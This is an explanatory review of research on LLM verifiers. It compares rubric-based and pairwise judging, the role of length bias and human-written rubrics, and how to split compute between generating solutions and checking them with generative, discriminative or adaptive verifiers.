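A verifier that reasons before its verdict may be able to work out what matters in an answer, so a rubric may add nothing. Testing this requires the same model to judge the same answers with and without a rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) made this comparison with two verifiers built from the open-weight models Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B. Both were trained with GRPO on 5,000 preference pairs to write an analysis before choosing an answer. The test pairs came from the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer.

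### Adding a rubric to a verifier that reasons

The untrained base models wrote the rubrics, each a short explanation followed by a list of yes-or-no questions. Most of these rubrics barely changed the probability the verifier gave the right answer. When Tulu's rubrics had an effect, they hurt more often than they helped.

Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 grade each from 1 to 5. They then selected 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (graded 4 or 5) and one bad one (graded 1 or 2).

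| Rubric given to the verifier | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The verifiers clearly responded to the rubrics, since Qwen's accuracy differed by 25 points between good and bad ones. But GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so a good rubric was, to some extent, one that already pointed to the right answer. The 74.7% is the accuracy Qwen could achieve if someone who knew the answer chose its rubric, which nobody can do in normal use. The figures for DeepSeek-GRM's filtered principles have the same limitation.

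### Learning which rubrics to ignore

C2, the system that gives the paper its name, trains one model to write helpful rubrics and another to reject misleading ones. It needs no human-written rubrics, only pairs with a known preference. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics and then judges the answers with each of them. The effect of a rubric *r* appears in the margin

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{right answer} \mid r) - \log p(\text{wrong answer} \mid r)$$

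which is positive when the model favours the right answer. If *m*₀ is the margin without a rubric, then *r* counts as helpful when *m*(*r*) is above both 0 and *m*₀, and as misleading when it is below both.

Suppose the model gives the right answer a 60% chance without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this to 80%, a margin of 1.39, is helpful. One that lowers it to 30%, a margin of −0.85, is misleading. One that lowers it only to 55% is neither, because the model still picks the right answer. The labels depend only on the rubric's effect on the verdict, so a rubric with odd criteria can still count as helpful.

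The rubric writer then trains with DPO on the most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair. The verifier trains with GRPO and is rewarded for reaching the right verdict and for correctly labelling the rubric as helpful or misleading. At inference, if the verifier labels a rubric helpful, it follows it. Otherwise, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

The next table gives average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

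| Verifier | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Trained to reason, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| The same, with its own rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| The same, with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Self-written rubrics lowered Tulu's average by 2.2 points and raised Qwen's by 0.9. C2 beat the reasoning verifier by 3.3 and 3.8 points. Qwen did as well with C2 as it did with rubrics from a model four times its size.

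For Tulu, the borrowed rubrics helped far more than C2 did. The 32-billion-parameter model that wrote them was given both answers, so its criteria may have reflected its own preference between the two, and Tulu may have adopted that preference. The experiment doesn't include the larger model's own verdicts, so it can't show whether having that model write rubrics for a weaker judge works better than using it as the judge.

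C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as one pass of the reasoning verifier. Kawabata and Sugawara also tested the reasoning verifier with majority voting, using the same number of tokens as C2. It still trailed C2 on RewardBench by about two points for Qwen and two to three for Tulu.

The ability to reject rubrics matters most when many of them are bad. With Qwen, as the share of good rubrics fell from 90% to 10%, the reasoning verifier's accuracy dropped from 73% to 52%, while C2's dropped only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu, C2 sometimes rejected useful rubrics, and when 90% of them were good, it did slightly worse than the verifier that accepted every rubric.

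Removing parts of C2 also suggests that judging rubrics matters a little more than writing them. On three of the benchmarks, the full Qwen version averaged 83.5%. The average fell to 82.0% with an untrained rubric writer, 81.2% with a verifier that couldn't reject rubrics, and 80.7% without misleading rubrics in the training data.

### Human rubrics on hard pairs

Rubrics written by people can help much more. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs from existing preference datasets. For each request, two annotators separately wrote a rubric without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, usually into four to six yes-or-no criteria. The same judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human one.

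| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges in the study did 22 to 28 points better with the human rubric than with one they wrote themselves. Writing their own rubric gained the judges less than five points, except for DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini.

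The first column understates what a judge can do without a rubric. The judges had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so writing their own rubric was also their only chance to reason in writing. The pairs were also designed to be hard. In many of them, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident or at least 1.5 times as long, so a judge that favors these features can score below 50%.

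Some verifiers that write free rationales also did poorly. RM-R1, with 32 billion parameters, scored 44.6%, and a 49-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored 50.7%. However, these are different models from the ones that used rubrics. Some pairs were also included in the collection because judge models had made reasoning errors on them, which puts free rationales at a disadvantage.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. It used the same pairs and describes its direct judges as reasoning in free form. GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% when it compared the answers directly and 60.3% with its own rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.9% directly and 60.1% with rubrics. Writing a rubric first made little difference for either model.

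In one RubricBench request, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate, ask for it and not calculate from guesses. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, and a judge using it prefers an answer that assumes 3% to one that asks for the rate.

As with the croissant rubric, the person who wrote the criteria had already done the hardest part of the judging, which here was recognizing that the question can't be answered as it stands. Much of the 22-to-28-point gain therefore comes from information that people put into the rubrics and that a judge without a rubric never received.

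Adding more model-written criteria didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 75.4% with two human criteria to 85.3% with eight. Zhang and colleagues also found that the best of five automatic methods recovered 54% of the human criteria, and that over half of the criteria from every method matched none of the human ones. Unmatched criteria may still be valid, but they take weight away from the ones that matter.

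Even with human rubrics, the best judges reached only about 85%. One reason is that they still made the final choice themselves and didn't always follow the rubric. In a programming example, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge added another to break the tie.

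Criteria can work well even when people don't write them. The refined rubrics in *Support Vector Rubrics* scored 23.8 points higher than self-written ones with the same judge and came within 0.3 points of the human rubrics. The human rubrics were still better on safety, where the deciding criterion may be rare, such as when to refuse.

Human-written rubrics aren't always good either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three sets of rubrics for questions that need long, research-based answers. In pairwise comparisons, the paper's own content rubrics won 70% of the time, rubrics that a model wrote from its general knowledge won 40%, and human-written rubrics won 28%. The same team built the winning rubrics and ran the comparison, but the human-written rubrics also lost to the ones a model wrote from general knowledge.

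### What the rubric writer has seen

A rubric can also make a judge much worse than it would be without one. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B write rubrics and then apply them. They tested the judges on JudgeBench and on about 10,000 human choices from the preference part of PPE.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
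|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Both judges did 10 to 16 points worse with rubrics based on the question alone. Without information about how answers to a question tend to differ, a model will probably write general criteria that both answers meet, or criteria that the worse answer meets more often. On JudgeBench, where one model wrote both answers, general criteria are especially unlikely to separate them.

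In the third row, the rubric writer was given eight sample answers to the question, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This brought a large gain in one of the four columns. In the other three, the judge still did slightly better with no rubric.

Only the refined rubrics beat the rubric-free judge everywhere. The refinement method splits any criterion that more than two of the eight sample answers meet, because such a criterion does little to identify the best answer. It drops duplicates and any criterion that favours a small Llama model's answer over GPT-4o's. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to 20. Finally, the method gives less weight to criteria that tend to produce the same result.

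The reason for that step is an upper limit on the judge's error rate, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^{\top}\mu)^2}{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}\right)$$

where *w* contains the weights, *μ* measures how strongly each criterion points to the better answer, and *Σ* describes how much the criteria's errors vary and overlap. Suppose there are *n* equally weighted and equally informative criteria, and every two of them have errors with correlation *ρ*. The exponent is then proportional to

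$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Twenty uncorrelated criteria count as 20 independent ones, but with a correlation of 0.5 between them, they are equivalent to only about 1.9. A longer rubric therefore helps only if its new criteria check something different. Adjusting the weights to account for correlation raised GPT-4o's JudgeBench accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3%.

The sample answers mattered more. The refined rubrics scored 62.3% on JudgeBench when all eight answers came from GPT-4o and 72.4% when all eight came from Gemini. GPT-4o often gets these questions wrong, so the stronger model's answers probably supplied correct solutions that ended up in the criteria. About 11 of the 17.7 points that GPT-4o gained over judging without a rubric depended on those answers. Shen and colleagues didn't test a judge that saw the same eight answers but wrote no rubric. That test would have separated the effect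 of the extra information from the effect of the criteria.

### Testing a criterion before using it

Models are poor at recognising a bad criterion by reading it. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, had a model add one plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics, then asked two other models which version was better. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better version 40% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 15%. When they instead compared answers written to satisfy each version, they identified the better version 91% and 76% of the time.

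The team turned this into a procedure for building a rubric one criterion at a time. For each proposed criterion, a model writes an answer that meets it and all the existing criteria, then edits the answer as little as possible so that it fails only the new one. The criterion passes if a judge prefers the original answer.

That test alone accepts unnecessary criteria. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. Editing a two-step answer to break this rule leaves only "(C)", so the judge prefers the original and the criterion passes. But one step is enough to justify 29, since it is the only option not divisible by 3.

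A further test therefore takes the best answer the model can write that breaks the proposed criterion, and edits it to comply. Splitting the one-step justification into two steps doesn't improve the answer, so the criterion fails. The method keeps a criterion only if meeting it improves the answer in both tests.

When every criterion has the same weight, unnecessary criteria can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. In another of the paper's examples, a rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style. The correct answer, "Canberra", fails both style criteria and scores 1/3, while a wrong answer in the desired style scores 2/3.

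Across nine test sets from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench, rubrics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in a single pass gave an average accuracy of 71.1%, and the new method raised this to 79.2%. Using only one of the two tests gave 76.1% or 77.3%, depending on which test was used. Shen and colleagues' refinement method, with equal weights, reached only 71.6%, so its large gains did not carry over to this setting. The new method improved accuracy most on JudgeBench's reasoning questions, from 62.1% to 89.6%, and hardly changed it on coding.

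The choice of rubric writer again made a large difference. GPT-4.1-mini always applied the rubrics. On JudgeBench, it reached 64.0% with rubrics GPT-4.1 had built through the full procedure, and 78.7% with rubrics the newer GLM-5.1 had written in a single attempt. For questions with a definite answer, a strong writer can put that answer into the rubric. The rubric in the prime-number example begins with the criterion "Select (C) 29".

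Yang and colleagues compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so their results show how to write better criteria but not whether the best rubric beats a good judge with no rubric.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

The largest reported advantage for judging without criteria comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed documents for 30 realistic tasks, such as drafting arguments against a summary judgment brief. For some tasks, a lawyer scored three documents, one at a time, on a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For others, the lawyer saw the documents in pairs and chose the better one in each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

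Comparing the methods requires knowing which documents are better, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write every document and told it to aim for one of three levels: excellent, good or intermediate. The level applied to six qualities at once, including depth, precision, completeness and nuance. A method does well if it ranks the three levels in the intended order.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
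|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers' judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per score or choice | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap in rank correlation looks much larger than the gap in single comparisons, mostly because the rankings pool many comparisons. Each task had about 17 pairwise choices for each pair of levels. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, it is right only about 64% of the time. Having only three levels per task also makes the correlation sensitive to mistakes, since swapping two neighbouring levels lowers that task's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

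The time saved by comparing documents instead of scoring them also depends on how many there are. Three documents need three scores or three comparisons. For ten documents, scoring takes about 47 minutes at the median time, while comparing all 45 pairs takes about 86. Assessors can skip many of those pairs, but the saving still shrinks as the collection grows.

### How much of the result is length

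In 99.3% of the pairs, the document meant to be better was also the longer one, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have seemed to judge quality almost perfectly.

Yang and colleagues tested this with 300 further judgments by 12 of the lawyers. They kept each excellent document and had the model lengthen the weaker document paired with it. The share of comparisons in which these lawyers preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% before the rewrite to 43.7% after it.

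To estimate the part that length plays, the team assumed that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If *Q* is the effect of everything else and *L* the effect of length, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

which gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance, and with equal lengths they would choose the excellent document about 57% of the time. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the two figures cover different sets of comparisons and nobody rescored the rewritten documents with the rubrics.

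Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer legal memo can cover more exceptions and risks. The rewritten documents may also have improved as they got longer. But the experiment does not show how much of the pairwise advantage comes from recognising quality.

The most experienced lawyers' choices are another reason to doubt the intended order. Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the supposedly better document only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. They may also have valued something other than what the prompts varied.

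### Why the legal rubrics did badly

Most criteria in the legal rubrics didn't distinguish better documents from worse ones. When the team compared documents of different levels on the same criterion, the scores tied about three-quarters of the time. The better document scored higher in roughly 13% to 14% of comparisons and lower in 11%. The rubrics predate the experiment, and most of the criteria the team examined concern completeness, so a document that covers the required points can get nearly full marks whether its reasoning is subtle or routine.

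The rubrics also deduct points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. These deductions changed the lawyers' rankings little but GPT-5.4's a lot. The model first awarded intermediate, good and excellent documents an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, which is the intended order. It then deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, leaving net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Excellent documents outscored intermediate ones on 83% of tasks without deductions, but on only 37% with them.

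Longer documents give a judge more to object to, so those deductions may be excessive. But the longer documents may also have contained more errors, in which case a rubric that penalised them would be correct and would still appear to perform badly in this experiment.

Pairwise choice also matched the intended order more often than rubric scores did for all eight models the team tested as judges. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89.0% of pairwise comparisons and 46.5% of comparisons based on rubric scores. The figures were 82.0% and 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 59.9% and 42.7% for GPT-5.4. The team didn't repeat the length test with these judges, so a preference for longer documents could explain much of the higher figures. Claude may also favour text from an earlier Claude model.

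A separate test with GPT-5.4 used documents with mixed quality levels, such as excellent depth but intermediate precision. Pairwise choices still did better, at 58% against 45%, so the advantage doesn't depend on all six qualities varying together, at least for that judge.

The study changes two things at once, because the lawyers either used criteria on one document or compared two documents without criteria. People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to grade one alone, which could explain the result even if the criteria did no harm. Separating the effects would need two more groups, one giving each document a single overall mark and the other comparing pairs with the rubric. RubricBench tested something similar to the second group with LLM judges, which chose between two answers with or without criteria, and the human rubrics helped them a lot.

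### What a list of criteria still offers

A rubric leaves a record of how each score was made up, which a pairwise choice does not. The JudgmentBench team could trace GPT-5.4's odd rankings to the penalties because the rubric scores were already split into awards and penalties. Measuring how much the pairwise choices depended on length required new documents and 300 more judgments.

Rubrics also give partial credit. If one memo meets nine of ten criteria and another meets eight, both are nearly finished, and the writer can see from the unmet criteria what to fix. A pairwise choice produces a winner even when both memos are unusable.

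Once written, a rubric can score any number of new answers to the same question, while a pairwise system needs new comparisons for each one. But in their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe evidence that criteria written by one model stay consistent when that model applies them but not when others do. They also cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some standard of quality with which its scores don't correlate at all. The proof doesn't show that anyone holds such a standard, but it supports writing a separate list for each question, as HealthBench's physicians did.

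The same survey points out that rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than they separate good answers from excellent ones, because strong answers meet nearly every criterion. The ties in the legal study fit this pattern. A developer could therefore use a rubric to remove answers that miss something essential and then compare the rest directly. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that assessors still choose between two documents but use the rubric as a guide. They haven't tested this with lawyers.

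## What verification costs and how to spend the compute

GenRM's main results relied on 32 rationales per candidate solution, and a rationale can be as long as the solution it checks. The same compute could instead generate many more solutions, and self-consistency would then select the most common answer among them. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same amount of compute.

### Counting the cost

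A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so the number of tokens is a reasonable measure of cost. Suppose a model writes *S* solutions to a problem and then *V* rationales about each of them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the total cost as

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a rationale divided by the length of a solution. Self-consistency has no rationales, so it costs *S*.

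With 16 solutions, 32 checks of each and λ = 1, the total is 16 + 512 = 528. Self-consistency could generate 528 solutions with the same compute. Rationales tend to be longer than solutions, because the verifier works through several steps in detail before giving its verdict. Singhi's team let their trained verifier write twice as much as the solver (λ = 2), which would raise the total to 1,040.

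### Voting against written checks

One study trained Llama-3.1-8B to verify solutions by imitating GPT-4o's rationales, while the original Llama model wrote the solutions. On 128 MATH problems, Best-of-N with 32 checks per solution matched the accuracy of self-consistency while using a quarter as many solutions. But when the compute for the checks was counted, self-consistency was more accurate at small compute budgets, and the verifier needed eight times as much compute to match it.

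Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The verifier eventually beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%, using 128 times as much compute. This was close to the experiment's maximum, since 256 solutions with 32 checks each take 16,640 units of compute by the formula, 130 times as much as 128 solutions without checks.

The pattern was similar for other models and tests. AIME is a difficult competition for high-school students, and GPQA consists of advanced science questions.

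| Model and verifier | Test | Compute to match self-consistency | Gain over self-consistency | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256× |
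| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Some of these gains are tiny. The 2.5% gain on GPQA is fewer than two of the test's 64 problems. The benefit was clearest on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the trained Llama verifier improved on self-consistency by up to 30% in relative terms, probably because the correct answer to a hard problem is often not the most common one.

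The multiples also depend on the quality of each check. Most settings needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well, which suggests that single checks were noisy. When Llama was trained to verify rather than only prompted, it reached the same accuracy with as little as a sixteenth of the compute. All these models are now old, and Singhi and colleagues expected the compute needed to fall as models got better at verification.

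None of these results apply to proofs or essays, which have no final answers to count.

### Dividing the budget

With too few solutions, there may be no correct one to find. With too few checks, the verifier may fail to recognise it. To find the right balance, Singhi's team tried up to 128 solutions with up to 128 checks of each, noted the best combination at every budget and fitted a curve. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best numbers grew as

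$$S \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V \propto C^{0.39}$$

A budget ten times as large therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the exponents were 0.75 and 0.32, which gives 5.6 times as many solutions and 2.1 times as many checks. The exponents describe only how these numbers grow with the budget, so a developer still has to find a good starting point for each model and task.

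A verifier can also steer a solution while the model is writing it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a fixed budget of 36, the number of separate solutions multiplied by the number of candidates for each step. The best results typically came from 6 solutions with 6 candidates per step, or 9 solutions with 4. Giving the verifier's scores too much weight could reduce accuracy, possibly because this amplifies errors in the scores.

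Another option is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compared ways of improving a finished answer, and checking only selected answers worked best. On mathematics, however, a longer first attempt used compute more efficiently.

### Adding a cheap verifier to the vote

A discriminative verifier uses far less compute because it scores a solution without generating text. A model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, but it has to generate new tokens one after another. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier and applied it to solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

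Writing 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took an average of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), and scoring them all with a discriminative verifier added 2%. Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, needed 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to check all 32 solutions once, about 76 times as much as the discriminative verifier. Heimdall's larger size accounts for a factor of about 21, and most of the rest comes from writing the rationales.

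The cheap verifier was not good enough to replace the vote. Best-of-N selection with its scores did worse than self-consistency on three of four tests, because among many candidates a few wrong ones get very high scores. Montgomery and colleagues therefore tested two hybrids that also consider how often each answer occurs. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The other hybrid averages those scores and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

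$$\text{value}(a) = \frac{1}{n_a} \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} r_i \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the score of solution *i*, *n*ₐ is the number of solutions with answer *a*, *N* is the number of all solutions and α is 0.5. The paper calls this pessimistic verification, but it is a different rule from the veto of the same name that Huang's team applied to proofs.

Suppose 18 of 32 solutions give the answer 5, with an average score of 0.4. Another 13 give 7, with an average of 0.7 and none above 0.9, and one gives 12, with a score of 0.95. Self-consistency picks 5 and Best-of-N picks 12. The weighted totals are 7.2, 9.1 and 0.95, so weighted self-consistency picks 7. With the penalty, the values are about 0.31, 0.58 and 0.08, and the second hybrid also picks 7.

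| Method, with 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, for comparison | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Self-consistency | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score with penalty | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The better hybrid scored 0.8 to 2.5 points higher than self-consistency. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, 2.5 points is less than one problem on average. But the hybrid used only 2% more compute.

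### Where the two studies agree

Montgomery's team also compared the hybrids with Heimdall at equal compute budgets. On AIME 2025, with 13.8 minutes per problem on one graphics processor, hybrid selection was 15.3 percentage points more accurate. The gap was this large because writing one solution and checking it twice took the full 13.8 minutes, so Heimdall had only one solution to choose from. In the same time, the hybrid could write and score 16 solutions. At 15.7 minutes, roughly enough for Heimdall to check four solutions twice, the hybrid's lead fell to 2.8 points.

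With two checks per solution, Heimdall's most efficient setting, the hybrids outperformed generative verification up to 22.5 minutes or 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. That is enough for about 34 solutions with low-compute scores, or eight or nine with two written checks each. Beyond that point, generative verification was better because additional solutions had begun to add little.

Singhi's results follow the same pattern, although plain self-consistency was the best method at low budgets. In both studies, spending nearly all the compute on solutions works best when compute is scarce, and written checks become worthwhile once more solutions stop helping. The hybrid improves on self-consistency at low budgets with almost no extra compute. The crossover point depends on the solver, the verifier and the test, so neither study's figure is a general threshold.

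### Getting more information from each check

*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, the July 2026 framework that uses the probabilities of all the possible scores, tries to make each evaluation more informative. Its judge reads a task and two attempts at it, analyses both attempts and rates each on a 20-level scale. Each evaluation, on criterion *c* and repeat *k*, gives an expected score *E*, and the attempt's final score *R* is the average of them all:

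$$E_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi_g\, P_{c,k}(g), \qquad R = \frac{E_{1,1} + E_{1,2} + \dots + E_{C,K}}{CK}$$

where *C* is now the number of criteria, *K* the number of repeats and *G* the number of score tokens. *P* is the probability that the judge gives to score token *g*, and φ is that token's value as a number.

The main tests used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When the judge gave ordinary whole-number scores, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie.

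In one pair, both agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and confirmed that the outputs matched. The other compared outputs on an altered copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. Over 100 evaluations on a five-level scale, the judge's most likely scores tied 88 times and favoured the correct attempt 12 times. Settling the ties by coin flip would have made the judge right about 56 times. Expected scores on the same scale removed the ties but turned some of them into mistakes, so the judge was right 69 times and wrong 31 times. With 20 levels, expected scores were right 77 times.

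Over many pairs, using 20 score tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using just one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. A single evaluation with an expected score, calculated from the probabilities, was about as accurate as 16 with ordinary scores, so using the probabilities can replace many repeated evaluations.

The framework also splits correctness into three criteria: whether an attempt meets the specification, produces the right output format and avoids errors in its logs. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and all three together gave 78.3%. Using all three takes three times as many evaluations as using one. With the usual three criteria and eight repeats, each pair of attempts requires 24 evaluations.

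Some companies don't give users access to token probabilities. One workaround is to have GPT-5.5 write the analysis and pass it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose token probabilities are used to compute the score. A single evaluation done this way was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number score. Sixteen repeats added only 1.1 points, so there is little reason to run them with this method.

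### A tournament with fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons, or 4,560 evaluations at 24 per pair. The framework reduces this number with a tournament in three steps:

1. It arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each with the next. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so position bias tends to cancel out.
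2. It selects the *k* candidates with the best average results so far as pivots.
3. It compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The candidate with the best average over all its comparisons wins.

Comparisons with weak candidates reveal little about which of the strong ones is best, which is why the pivots come from the leaders. A comparison also counts for more when the scores are further apart. The tournament rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns them into each candidate's probability of being the better one, which is the credit it receives. The number of comparisons for *N* candidates is

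$$N + k(N - k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

For *N* = 20 and *k* = 3, this is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons instead of 190. The actual number is slightly lower because the algorithm doesn't repeat pairs from the circle.

| Selection method | Pairs compared over the whole benchmark | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | – | 52.6% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
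| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first comparisons. Comparing every pair instead of using one pivot takes about five times as many comparisons and adds 1.6 points, or between one and two of the 89 tasks. With five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, the framework raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector, which picks a successful attempt whenever there is one, would have reached 92.1%.

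### Checking only where it pays

A cheap score can also decide which candidates deserve an expensive check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best policy for finding one correct answer at the lowest expected cost. The policy checks a candidate only if its chance of passing is above a threshold τ that satisfies

$$c_{\text{ver}}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(h(R) - \tau,\, 0)\bigr] = \tau\, c_{\text{gen}}$$

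where *R* is the cheap score, *h*(*R*) is the chance that a candidate with that score passes, and the two costs are those of one expensive check and of generating and scoring one candidate. The expected total cost is the cost of a check divided by τ.

Suppose each candidate takes 1 unit of compute and each check takes 10. A fifth of the candidates get a high score and pass 60% of the time, and the others pass 5% of the time. A check is then worthwhile only if the candidate's chance of passing is above 40%, so only high-scoring candidates get one. Finding a candidate that passes takes 25 units on average, compared with about 69 if every candidate is checked.

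In practice, nobody knows these probabilities in advance. The paper's algorithm, ADAP, uses the low-compute scores only for ranking. It starts with a few candidates and checks, then increases both in rounds until a candidate passes. The proof guarantees only that ADAP's expected compute is at most 154 times the ideal. In experiments, its average compute was 2.9 times lower than that of the best fixed numbers of candidates and checks on competition mathematics, and 5.5 times lower on programming problems. These figures exclude problems for which no sampled candidate was correct.

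These experiments used an answer key or a set of hidden tests as the resource-intensive verifier, and in the theory, its verdict is final. A generative verifier could replace it, but it might accept a wrong answer and stop the search too early.

An answer may also have to satisfy several requirements that differ in how much they cost to check. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, study how to approve as many answers as possible under one budget. Their algorithm, BMA-GAI, repeatedly decides which answer to examine and which requirement to test next. It approves an answer only when there is enough evidence that its average score on every requirement is above a threshold. The cost of approving an answer is roughly proportional to

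$$\sum_{m} \frac{2 c_m}{\Delta_m^2}$$

where *c*ₘ is the cost of one check of requirement *m* and Δₘ is the distance between the answer's true average score and the threshold. With a cost of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, an average score of 0.9 contributes 12.5 to the sum and an average of 0.6 contributes 200. The algorithm therefore tries to approve clear cases first. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, no equally reliable method can approve more answers as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

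Xue and colleagues tested BMA-GAI on 100 GSM8K questions with one solution each. The check that used the least compute looked for a readable final answer, the next solved the problem again and compared answers, and the one that used the most did so five times and took the majority. On small budgets, spreading the checks evenly approved almost nothing, while BMA-GAI approved far more answers and also ended with the most correct ones. An approved answer can still be wrong, because a model that repeats its own mistake will approve it.

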